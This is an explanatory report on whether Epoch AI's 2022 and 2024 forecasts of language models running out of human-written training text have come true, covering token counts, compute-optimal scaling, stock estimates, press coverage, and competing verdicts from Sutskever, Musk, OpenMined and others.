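# Have forecasts of running out of training text come true?

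## What it means to run out of training text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text that people have written. In the early 2020s developers trained each generation of models on far more text than the last, and researchers began to ask when the supply would run out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, forecast in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) that high-quality text would run out soon, probably before 2026. In a new version of the paper with the same title (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the group changed the date to somewhere between 2026 and 2032.

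The first deadline has passed, the later window has opened, and the largest published collections of training text have more than doubled in the meantime. Some people who follow the subject say the text ran out more or less on schedule, others say the forecasts failed, and others say the question stopped mattering. They disagree partly about facts, but a good part of the disagreement arises because people use "run out" for at least three different situations.

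### Tokens, words and passes

Before a language model processes text, software called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, or punctuation marks. An English token averages about 0.8 of a word. Villalobos and colleagues got that figure by running three tokenizers over a thousand random web pages. The tokens averaged 4.2 to 4.4 characters and the words averaged 5.5, including a space, and 4.4 divided by 5.5 is 0.8. Meta used roughly 15 trillion tokens for its Llama 3 models in 2024, which would be about 12 trillion words if all of it were English prose. The same researchers calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year. At that rate, they would type the equivalent of Llama 3's training text in about two months.

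The conversion is loose. With the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, a token covers about 4.2 characters of a book but only 2.5 characters of computer code. Meta's Llama Team reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its new tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, up from 3.17 with the previous one, so the same English text now counts as about a fifth fewer tokens. This change is small compared with the uncertainty about how much text exists, which spans a factor of ten in the 2024 forecast, but it is large enough that a ten per cent difference in token count between two developers' corpora means little.

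Forecasts of running out of training text concern pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training a model. The collection of text that a developer uses for this stage is called the training corpus. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token of a passage, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual next token. The software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the right token more likely. This happens trillions of times. Only after pretraining does the developer tune the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

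"Training tokens" can refer to two different counts. Unique tokens are the tokens in the corpus, counted once. Tokens seen are all the tokens the model processes, including repeats. If a developer trains a model on four full passes through a one-trillion-token corpus, there are four trillion tokens seen but still only one trillion unique tokens. Each full pass is called an epoch, which is unrelated to the research group's name.

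A model can be trained on more tokens than its dataset contains, or fewer. According to a table of models that Epoch AI maintains, Meta's LLaMA-65B, from 2023, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, of which about 1.34 trillion were unique, because Meta sampled some sources more than once. Skywork-13B's developers had a corpus of 6 trillion tokens and trained on only about half of it. For Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, the table lists 8 trillion tokens plus a later 1 trillion, with a note that the last trillion may have been new text or the start of a second pass. Developers often publish one number without saying which count it is. Judging whether text is running out requires the number of unique tokens, which is how Villalobos and colleagues defined dataset size in 2022.

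### How much text a model needs

A developer with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total is roughly $C = 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens processed. If $C$ is fixed, doubling the size of the model halves the amount of text it can be trained on.

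Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best split between model size and training text by training more than 400 models at DeepMind. In one of their three methods, they trained models of many sizes with the same computation budget and compared their errors. Models that were too small or too large for the budget did clearly worse than one in between. As the budget grew, the best model size and amount of text grew in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call training with the best split for a given budget compute-optimal training.

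The new rule greatly increased the demand for text. For a tenfold increase in computation, earlier advice had been to make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Under the new rule, both grow by a little over three times. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule with a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, used the same computation but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On a broad exam of academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0.

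If $D$ is always 20 times $N$, the amount of computation determines the amount of text: $D = \sqrt{20C/6}$. A hundred times the computation requires ten times the text. Forecasters can therefore project the demand for text from projected computing budgets, as Epoch AI did as part of its forecast.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best treated as a convention for comparing models, because another developer's text and methods can give a different ratio. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the original paper was ambiguous about the sizes of its own models, by as much as 15.2 per cent, but that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever reading they used. That is reassuring about the original experiments, but it was a reanalysis of the same runs. When Meta fitted its own curve for Llama 3, it got 402 billion parameters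 on 16.55 trillion tokens for its largest budget, or about 41 tokens per parameter.

Developers now train models on far more text than Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 70B has the same number of parameters as Chinchilla, but Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, which is a little over ten times Chinchilla's ratio. Such a model is usually called "overtrained", though nothing is wrong with it. Overtraining means training a smaller model on more tokens than is compute-optimal so that it takes less compute to run.

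A company would do this to reduce the computation needed to run the model. By the formula above, Llama 3 70B took about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train. The compute-optimal use of those operations would have been to train a model of about 230 billion parameters on 4.6 trillion tokens. By the scaling law, that model would have been somewhat better, but it would have needed more than three times as much computation for every token it produced, because computation per token rises with the number of parameters. A company with many users would have to do that extra computation over and over. Meta (2024) wrote when it announced Llama 3 that smaller models are "generally preferred" for this reason.

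Llama 3 70B was trained on ten times as much text as a compute-optimal model with the same number of parameters, but only 3.3 times as much as a compute-optimal model trained with the same amount of computation (15 trillion tokens against 4.6 trillion). The second ratio is about the square root of the first, and it is the right one to use in a forecast that starts from computing budgets.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens seen | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of 20 |
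|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1 | 0.05 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,900 | 94 |

The smallest Llama is the extreme case, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to illustrate the same trade between training cost and running cost. Meta's largest model is close to the optimum on Meta's own curve. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers overtrain their biggest models least, because the extra computation costs most for those models. Even so, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters in models that anyone can download has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. The distinction between active and total parameters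 matters because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 22 training tokens per parameter counting all its parameters and 400 counting only the active ones.

The more heavily developers overtrain their largest models, the sooner a forecast has them needing all the text there is.

### A stock that nobody uses up

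Training a model on text doesn't use the text up the way an engine burns oil, so text can never run out in that sense. Meta trained models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens each, and afterwards the web pages were all still available for Meta or anyone else to use again.

The forecasters compared the stock of public, human-written text fit to train on with the corpus used in the largest single training run. Corpora were growing much faster than people were adding to the stock, so one would eventually be as large as the stock. The exhaustion date is the year in which a projection says this will happen. The sizes of separate runs are not added together, so a thousand laboratories that each train on the same tenth of the web are no closer to exhausting the stock than one laboratory would be.

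Exhaustion in this sense, which one might call full use, limits the growth of training corpora drawn from public human text. After the exhaustion date, a developer could still train on all of that text as often as it liked, but there would not be enough of it to make the next corpus several times larger.

People also say that text has run out when they mean that adding more of it no longer improves a model enough to be worth the trouble. This is a claim about diminishing returns, and full use does not come into it. Hoffmann and colleagues described a model's error at predicting text with the formula

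$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $E$ is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, the middle term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the last term is the penalty for having seen a limited amount of text. As $D$ grows the last term shrinks, more slowly with each added trillion, and it never reaches zero. So the formula contains no amount of text beyond which more is useless. Somebody has to decide what gain is worth paying for, and the answer changes with the price of computation.

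The Llama 3 announcement gives some evidence of how much additional text still helped in 2024. Meta put the compute-optimal amount for its 8-billion-parameter model at about 200 billion tokens, but wrote that both this model and the 70-billion-parameter one "continued to improve log-linearly" up to 15 trillion, 75 times that amount. Log-linear improvement means that each doubling of the text yields roughly the same gain, so the last doubling, which took 7.5 trillion tokens, helped no more than the doubling from 200 to 400 billion. Meta was describing its own models at a product launch, and the claim concerns text it had already filtered for quality. If the best text goes into the corpus first, the next trillion tokens may well improve a model less than the formula predicts.

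A developer can also run short of text at any time, however much text exists, because it cannot get access to it. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens (a thousand trillion), and that private messaging services hold about as much again. Adding the upper estimate for the public web would bring the total to three quadrillion. They doubted that much of the text on closed platforms and messaging services would be used for training. Using it would gravely violate users' privacy and probably bring lawsuits, its quality is likely to be lower than that of web pages, and it is split among competing companies. Even if one developer could get it all, they estimated that this would postpone the exhaustion date by only about a year and a half.

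Either of these situations can easily occur without the other. A laboratory might find that more web text hardly helps because what remains is poor, even though most of the public stock is still unused. Or it might use the whole stock and find that its model would still gain from more text. So an executive's complaint that good data is scarce does not confirm a forecast about full use, and the complaint can still be right when the training corpus is much smaller than the stock.

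Both of Epoch AI's forecasts are for the date of full use. The 2022 paper estimates when datasets will become "as large as the total stock of data", and the 2024 version estimates when a single training run will use the whole stock. The 2024 version leaves private text out of the stock and adjusts the stock for quality. Villalobos and colleagues wrote that progress could continue after full use, because developers could keep adding parameters while the corpus stayed the same size. By their model, the gains could equal those from up to a further hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training before levelling off.

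## What the 2022 and 2024 forecasts predicted

Epoch AI's 2022 and 2024 forecasts each use a chart with two lines, one for the stock of text and one for the size of the largest training corpus. The forecast exhaustion date is where the lines meet. The researchers revised both lines between 2022 and 2024. They posted the 2024 paper at the same preprint server address as the 2022 paper, so a link from 2022 now opens the 2024 version. This makes it easy to quote a date from one paper and the reasoning from the other.

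### The 2022 forecast

The argument that language models would soon run short of text slightly predates the first paper. In the 2022 essay "chinchilla's wild implications", the blogger nostalgebraist applied the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted for a model's error. Adding parameters shrinks only one of the formula's two penalties. The other, for limited text, shrinks only with more text, so the essay concluded that training data would soon become the bottleneck for large language models. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling*, a later attempt to reproduce the fit, lists the essay among several works that relied on poorly fitted values. The forecasts are less vulnerable to this problem because their main calculation needs only the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

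Villalobos and colleagues forecast when training text would run out. In 2022 they distinguished two stocks of text. High-quality text was the kind developers then preferred for training, roughly half scraped web pages and half curated collections such as books and scientific papers. They estimated that there were 9 trillion words of it (about 11 trillion tokens), with a range from 4.6 trillion to 17 trillion words. The other stock, which they called low-quality, included all kinds of text and was far larger.

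On the demand side, the largest corpus at the time held about 2 trillion words, and the largest corpora had been doubling in size every 15.8 months. According to *Will We Have Enough Data?*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the largest high-quality text datasets grew from about 100,000 words in 1992 to a trillion in 2022.

The high-quality stock was 4.5 times the size of the largest corpus. At the historical rate, the largest corpus would grow to that size in a little over two doublings, or 34 months. Counting from autumn 2022, this gives a rough exhaustion date of summer 2025. The researchers' median date was about a year earlier, so their full model presumably had a higher starting level of demand than the largest corpus suggests, or faster growth in demand.

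The full model projected demand in two ways. The first continued the historical trend in corpus sizes. The researchers thought this was likely to mislead, because an abnormally large increase in computing power had driven the trend over the previous decade. The second projected computing budgets and used the Chinchilla rule to calculate how much text they would require. The table gives the median exhaustion dates, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets. Dates are in decimal years, so 2024.5 is the middle of 2024.

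| Stock | Demand follows the historical trend | Demand follows computing budgets |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.5 to 2025.7) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |
| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062.8) | 2038.8 (2032 to 2049.8) |

The choice of projection moved the median date for running out of low-quality text by eight years, but it hardly changed the date for high-quality text because that date was so close.

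The Epoch AI researchers' best guess was that high-quality text would run out in 2024, and their model implied about a 95 per cent chance that it would run out by the end of 2025. The headline date was "before 2026", which matches the late ends of the two intervals. This is why people attribute both 2024 and 2026 to the same forecast.

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) warned in *Will we run out of ML data?*, their summary for Epoch AI's website, that all their conclusions relied on "unrealistic assumptions" that trends in the use and production of data would continue and that nobody would make a major advance in data efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from a given amount of text. They thought such advances quite likely, because a shortage of unlabelled data had never held anyone back before, so there were probably easy gains that nobody had yet had reason to look for. They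 also mentioned that developers might learn to extract high-quality text from low-quality sources, which was a large part of why they changed their predicted date two years later.

The 2022 forecast also gave about a 20 per cent chance that a lack of training data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. The researchers did not get this figure from their model. They polled some of their colleagues at Epoch AI and took the geometric mean of the answers. It is the nearest thing in the forecast to a judgement about whether running out would matter. The researchers thought a significant slowdown was unlikely, even though they expected high-quality text to be fully used within about three years.

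### The stock in the 2024 version

In 2024 the researchers stopped dividing text into high-quality and low-quality and estimated a single stock. They started from the size of the indexed web, the part of the web that search engines list.

Google does not publish a reliable count of the pages in its index, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred one from word frequencies. For example, if a word appears on one page in a hundred in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, the index should contain about 250 billion pages. They did this with 100 words chosen to range from common to rare, and the median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95 per cent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

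The average page in Common Crawl, a free archive of scraped web pages, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Combining these figures with the central estimate of the page count gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. The researchers instead ran a simulation that drew each input from its range of plausible values, and got a median of 510 trillion, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about the page count.

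They compared this estimate with two others. Common Crawl alone holds about 130 trillion tokens, which is a rough lower bound. For an upper bound, they used user statistics from the big platforms to estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They then scaled this figure by the number of internet users in each of the other years and added up the years. The total was 3,100 trillion tokens, but it includes text that search engines cannot reach.

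The stock also grows, though slowly. The evidence on its growth rate is contradictory, because Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade even though people keep writing new pages. The researchers suggested that dead links might cancel out much of the new material, or that Google might cap the index. They settled on growth of between 0 and 10 per cent a year, but the exact figure matters little because demand more than doubles each year.

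Two adjustments turn this raw stock into the effective stock, and a later part of this report examines the evidence for them. First, much of the web is unfit for training. Villalobos and colleagues were 95 per cent confident that developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of web text, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse. Secondly, a developer can train on the same text more than once. Earlier experiments on repetition suggested that it could make a dataset worth between 3 and 15 times its actual size. The researchers cut the top of that range to 5, because getting to 15 would take a wasteful number of passes. (Their website summary gives the range as 2 to 5.)

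If filtering keeps a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens, about 100 trillion remain. Counting those three times gives about 300 trillion, the paper's central estimate of the effective stock, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The forecast's figure of 300 trillion tokens of good public text includes repeats, and the stock of unique tokens is nearer 100 trillion. This makes the estimate awkward to compare with real corpora, because Villalobos and colleagues count a dataset's tokens without repeats but compare that count with a stock that includes them. A developer with 100 trillion unique tokens of good text would have nearly all of it, but the paper's chart would show that dataset at only a third of the stock.

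### The demand in the 2024 version

The demand line again combines two projections. For the first, the researchers fitted a trend to the dataset sizes of about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. Datasets had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1.9 to 3.0. They started the projection from about 10 trillion tokens, roughly the size of the largest datasets at the time. At that rate the largest corpus would have about 24 trillion tokens in 2025, 58 trillion in 2026, 138 trillion in 2027 and 332 trillion in 2028.

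Such a trend cannot go on for ever, since chips, electricity and money all limit how fast training runs can grow. The second projection allows for this. It begins with a forecast of $C$, the number of operations in the largest training run of each year, and converts it into tokens with the compute-optimal rule, $D = \sqrt{20C/6}$. Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest run to reach about $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations in 2028, a thousand times their estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. Putting that into the formula gives

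$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20}{6} \times 5 \times 10^{28}} \approx 4.08 \times 10^{14}$$

or 408 trillion tokens, for a model with about 20 trillion parameters.

The answer is also close to the size of the stock, as it should be in the year when the lines cross. The paper puts the stock at around 400 trillion tokens at the crossing in 2028, while Epoch AI's summary gives 300 trillion. Four years of growth at 5 per cent a year would turn 300 trillion into about 365 trillion, and both published figures are heavily rounded.

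The two projections stay close together until about 2030, after which the one based on computation slows down. The researchers thought the historical trend was simpler but hard to reconcile with reasonable assumptions about computing power. They were unsure which projection to believe, so they combined the two with equal weight.

### The dates, and what could move them

In the median forecast, developers fully use the stock of training text in 2028, and the 80 per cent interval runs from 2026 to 2032. If they have not done so by 2033, the forecast will have missed, though the interval leaves a one-in-five chance that the date falls before 2026 or after 2032.

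These dates assume that developers train their largest models compute-optimally. Overtraining by a factor of 5, meaning 100 tokens per parameter, multiplies the demand for text by the square root of 5, or about 2.2. A run of about $6 \times 10^{27}$ operations would then use the whole stock, and this would happen in 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 multiplies the demand by 10. By the same formula, a run of about $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations would then use 300 trillion tokens, and Villalobos and colleagues put the date at 2025.

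They chose these factors using a small economic model in which a developer divides a fixed computing budget between training a model and running it for customers to maximize profit. Customers buy more when the model is better and less when it costs more. If they care a lot about price, the developer does best with a small, cheap model trained on an enormous amount of text. Modest price sensitivity led to training close to the compute-optimal ratio. Stronger sensitivity led to overtraining by a factor of about 5, and one more extreme combination led to a factor of about 100.

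The researchers considered an overtraining factor of 5 reasonable. Meta overtrained its largest Llama 3 model by a factor of about 2 and its smallest by a factor of 94, so the 2025 date assumes that developers would overtrain their largest models about as much as Meta overtrained its smallest. Epoch AI did not expect that to happen, so 2025 is the wrong date to judge its forecast by.

Villalobos and colleagues argued that public human text could not sustain scaling beyond this decade, but they did not predict that progress would stop at the exhaustion date. They thought developers would probably adopt other sources of data in time, and named synthetic data, learning from other kinds of data, and better data efficiency as the most likely ways around the problem. This complicates any test of the dates, because if developers turn to other sources early, their corpora of human text may stop growing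 before they reach the size of the stock. The date, or at least the trend on which it depended, would then be wrong even though the researchers had correctly predicted how developers would respond.

### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

The researchers gave two reasons for the change, both concerning the stock of text. First, they had assumed in 2022 that good training text had to include curated material, which is scarce. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages, which are much more plentiful, could outperform curated collections. This raised their estimate of the high-quality stock about fivefold. Second, experiments in 2023 showed that models could train on the same text several times without much loss, which raised the estimate by a further factor of 2 to 5.

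Together these changes multiply the old stock of about 10 trillion tokens by between 10 and 25, which brings it most of the way to 300 trillion. The thirtyfold increase postponed the date by only four years because demand that multiplies by 2.4 each year grows thirtyfold in just under four years. The researchers had also raised their estimate of how fast demand grows. The 2022 figure, a doubling every 15.8 months, means demand multiplies by about 1.7 each year, and at that rate the same increase in the stock would have postponed the date by six and a half years.

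Villalobos told Nature in 2024 that a stock ten times as large would allow only about three more years of scaling. The exhaustion date is therefore not very sensitive to errors in the estimated stock, which is the main reason to take the date seriously even though that estimate spans a factor of ten. The date is quite sensitive to growth in demand. If a corpus of 10 trillion tokens grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, it would take more than eight years to reach 300 trillion, and the date would slip from 2028 to about 2032.

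### How the dates reached the public

Most people learned of these forecasts through news stories and annual reports, where the year 2026 appeared repeatedly with different meanings. The 2022 forecast was that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026, whereas in the 2024 forecast 2026 was the earliest year of the interval for the whole effective stock. Epoch AI had postponed its central date by four years, but someone who read only headlines could easily have concluded that it had repeated its earlier forecast.

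Some accounts misstated what 2026 meant in the forecasts. A passage from *MIT Technology Review* that Digital Scholarship reproduced described the usual kinds of training data as running out "as early as 2026", although Epoch AI had given 2026 as a late date. "As early as" was correct for the 2024 forecast, and it appears in the headline of O'Brien (2024), *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out of human-written text*, an Associated Press story that gave the full interval in its second sentence. A few days later, the Washington Times (2024) reported that models could run out of fresh data "by 2026" if the trend continued, which made the early end of the interval sound like the forecast itself.

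Coverage of the forecasts also tended to lose the distinction between high-quality text and all text. The Conversation's *Researchers warn we could run out of data to train AI* included the distinction in the body of the article, along with the condition that current trends continue, but its headline mentioned neither. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reprinted the full 2022 table and distinguished high-quality from low-quality language data in its text. However, it left out the warning about unrealistic assumptions and said that computer scientists could deplete the high-quality stock "by 2024". One of the two median dates had already passed when the report came out in April 2024.

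Journalists then shortened the forecast further. In *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, Quach (2024) wrote that the Stanford report predicted the largest models could run out of new text to scrape by the end of 2024. Quach also contacted the forecasters, which few others did. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told her that the group was about to revise its estimate and had become less sure how much the restriction to high-quality text mattered. He said there would still be enough public data "five or six years from now", meaning 2029 or 2030, a little later than the median the group published in June.

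O'Brien and the Nature feature also misdescribed parts of the forecast. O'Brien explained the later date partly by saying that researchers now sometimes "overtrain" on the same sources several times. Making several passes over the same text does postpone exhaustion, but overtraining brings it forward. The Nature feature gave the total stock of text on the internet as 3,100 trillion tokens and then reported that corpora would catch up with the available text around 2028, but the forecast has them catching up at about 400 trillion tokens. The same article said AI was "likely" to run out of training data in about four years, but that date was the median, which the forecasters think is as likely to be too early as too late.

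Some coverage kept the caveats. The DeepLearning.AI article noted the large margins of error and listed events that could make the projections wrong. Stanford's researchers replaced the old date in their next edition, but in a passage that Durner quotes on his blog, they wrote that the new projections "differ slightly" from the earlier ones, even though the estimated stock was thirty times as large. In 2026 they were still citing the interval from 2026 to 2032. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* reports that the interval now appears alongside the idea of "peak data", the point at which developers can effectively get no more good human-written text. A laboratory could reach that point well before any training run used the whole stock.

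### Claims that can be checked

Without the headlines, the two papers and their summaries come down to these predictions:

1. **High-quality text (2022).** There were about 9 trillion words of it, or 11 trillion tokens, and the largest corpus would match this amount before 2026, most likely in 2024.
2. **Low-quality text (2022).** The larger stock would last until some time between 2030 and 2050.
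3. **Effect on scaling (2022).** There was about a 20 per cent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.
4. **Growth of corpora (2024).** If the historical trend continued, the largest corpora would grow about 2.4 times a year from a base of 10 trillion tokens in 2024, which implies about 58 trillion in 2026.
5. **Size of the stock (2024).** The indexed web held about 510 trillion tokens, of which 10 to 40 per cent was usable. With an allowance for repetition, this made an effective stock of about 300 trillion, and at least 100 trillion.
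6. **Growth of computation (2024).** The largest training run would reach about $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations in 2028.
7. **Exhaustion date (2024).** If trends continued, a single run would use the whole effective stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Overtraining by a factor of 5 would bring this forward to 2027, and overtraining by a factor of 100 to 2025.
8. **What would follow (2024).** Scaling on public human text alone could not continue beyond this decade, and developers would probably find other sources of data that let them carry on.

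## Three readings of the outcome: borne out, refuted, made moot

People began to judge Epoch AI's forecasts well before the deadline in its 2022 forecast passed. Some said that developers had run out of text about when the forecasters expected. Others said that developers plainly hadn't, because training corpora kept growing. Others thought it hardly mattered, because developers had found different ways to improve their models. Very few compared a forecast with figures, and a fuller reading shows that several of the people best known for one verdict also hold another.

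### Borne out

The best-known statement that the text has run out comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist. Dastin (2024) reported for Reuters that on 13 December 2024, while accepting an award for a ten-year-old paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, he said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". According to *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, a transcript on a Chinese blog site, he argued that computing power keeps growing as chips, algorithms and clusters improve, but the data does not grow because "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said that developers had reached "peak data".

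Sutskever gave no figures for the size of the stock or of anyone's corpus. Like Epoch AI, he argued from two growth rates, but he assumed that the stock doesn't grow at all. This assumption matters little because the stock grows so slowly compared with demand. But growth rates alone don't show how close demand is to the size of the stock. The oil comparison doesn't show this either, because oil production peaks while there is still plenty of oil in the ground. Sutskever also said that the existing data would still let developers go "quite far".

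Sutskever was not claiming that anyone had trained on the whole stock of text. The Decoder, an AI news site, pointed out in its report of his talk that people can copy data files but not oil. It suggested that he was worried about how much knowledge a model can extract from the text, which is closer to a claim about diminishing returns.

Elon Musk, who launched the AI company xAI in 2023, went further a month later. In a livestream in January 2025, he said that "we've exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" in AI training, and that this happened "basically last year", according to TRT World. He didn't offer any figures either. If he meant that all the text had been used, his claim is hard to reconcile with the published numbers. Epoch AI's 2024 estimates imply about 100 trillion unique tokens of usable public text, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. To use up the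 stock in 2024, xAI would have needed a corpus nearly seven times as large as Meta's. Musk may have meant only that his engineers had collected everything they thought worth collecting, which could well be true.

TRT World also quoted Andrew Duncan of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, who said Musk's remark was consistent with a recent academic paper suggesting that public data could run out by 2026. The paper was presumably Epoch AI's. If the forecast is a reason to believe Musk, his remark can't also count as independent evidence for the forecast.

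Neema Raphael, the chief data officer of Goldman Sachs, gave the bluntest version in an episode of the bank's podcast *AI Exchanges* recorded on 25 September 2025. When the host asked whether AI developers would eventually run out of data, he replied, "We've already run out of data." As evidence, he cited the surprise over DeepSeek, the Chinese company that had built strong models for relatively little money. He said one popular hypothesis was that DeepSeek had trained its model on the output of another developer's model.

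This is weak evidence. Raphael was repeating a hypothesis about another company, and even if it is correct, a developer might train on another model's output just because it is cheap. He also works with a bank's data, not an AI laboratory's. When the host asked whether the shortage would hold the technology back, he said he didn't think so.

The most recent statement, which carries more institutional weight, comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The first of twelve takeaways in the panel's third report, published on 10 November 2026, is that scaling is "running into data and compute constraints" and that the frontier is shifting toward reasoning and the computation a model does while answering (reprinted in Smith, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How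 AI Has Entered the Mainstream*). *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the data constraint as a shortage of new, high-quality data.

That supports the view that good text has become scarce, but it doesn't support any particular date for running out. The panel also listed data alongside compute, so its takeaway doesn't establish which has held developers back more.

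The case for this verdict is stronger than any of these speakers made it. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 11 trillion tokens and expected the largest corpus to match it in 2024. Meta's corpus passed that size in 2024, so the forecasters got the growth in demand about right. Within a year of that, two people who had run leading laboratories said publicly that the data was used up or had stopped growing. Their testimony deserves some weight, because people at such laboratories can see corpora that outsiders can't.

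### Refuted

The growth of training corpora past 11 trillion tokens is also the best evidence that the 2022 forecast failed. If that had been all the good text there was, developers would have had to stop enlarging their corpora at about that point or add text that made their models worse. They did neither, and by 2025 the largest published corpus had reached 36 trillion tokens, more than three times the supposed limit. In 2024 the forecasters raised their estimate of the stock about thirtyfold and moved the median date for exhausting it to 2028.

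The 2022 researchers called their own assumptions unrealistic, but that caveat doesn't make their estimate correct. Anyone who had planned for good text to run out by the end of 2025 would have planned badly.

None of this refutes the 2024 forecast. Its 80 per cent interval runs to 2032, so corpora can keep growing for years without contradicting it. People who call the forecasts refuted usually mean the older one or the more general idea that data is scarce.

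A contributor to *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, an online discussion of scaling, accepted that text could become a problem in later years but argued that models trained with 2024 levels of computation should still have more than enough. The compute-optimal formula gives the same answer. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, for which the formula gives

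$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20}{6} \times 3.8 \times 10^{25}} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{13}$$

or 11 trillion tokens. A run with ten times the computation would need about 36 trillion, still well under half of the 100 trillion unique tokens. Heavy overtraining would raise these figures, but a laboratory that trained its largest models close to the compute-optimal ratio had no need of the whole stock in 2024.

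The most direct reply to Sutskever and Musk is OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, which appeared later in 2025. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for using private data without exposing it, estimates that people have trained, evaluated and deployed AI on less than 0.01 per cent of all data. The rest, more than 180 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), belongs to individuals, companies and governments, and it doubles every two years. It includes hospitals' health records and laboratories' experimental results, which don't appear on the public web.

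The percentage is less informative than it looks, because it would be minute even if developers had trained on every public web page. At four bytes a token, a corpus of 36 trillion tokens takes up about 144 terabytes, which is less than a billionth of 180 zettabytes. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the text of the entire indexed web would take up about two thousand terabytes, or roughly a hundred-millionth of that total. The zettabyte total counts every kind of data, and very little of it can be prose. Epoch AI estimates that even the private prose on social platforms and in messages would postpone the exhaustion date by only about a year and a half.

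OpenMined has a stronger point about the text people produce by using AI. According to its figures, ChatGPT's users send about 2.5 billion prompts a day. If the average prompt were 40 tokens long, which is only a guess, that would be 100 billion tokens a day and 36 trillion a year, as much as the largest published corpus of 2025. Much of it would be repetitive, private or pasted in from elsewhere. But the forecasters didn't count this human text, and one company receives it without having to scrape the web.

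OpenMined concedes a good deal on the narrower question that Epoch AI asked. It grants that no other public corpus is as rich as the web and that "the low-hanging fruit has been eaten". It attributes the industry's move from ever-larger models towards products partly to the lack of more large sets of web data. It objects to the word "data" in Sutskever's and Musk's statements, and it is right to, because a shortage of public web text is not a shortage of data in general. But someone could accept every claim OpenMined makes and still expect a training run to use the whole public stock of text by 2028.

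### Made moot

Those who call the question moot argue that developers kept improving their models without needing a corpus several times larger each time. Developers used synthetic data, which is text that a model has written or rewritten, and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it according to a score. They also let models use more computation on each answer. If these methods work well enough, the year in which a training corpus matches the stock of text matters little.

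Sutskever fits this reading as well as any other. Straight after announcing peak data, he said people were already trying agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps), synthetic data and computation at the time of answering. He then showed a graph of brain size against body size in mammals. Most mammals fall along one line, but humans and their extinct relatives follow a line with a different slope. He took this as a biological precedent for finding something else to scale, and said developers had so far scaled only the first thing they had worked out how to scale.

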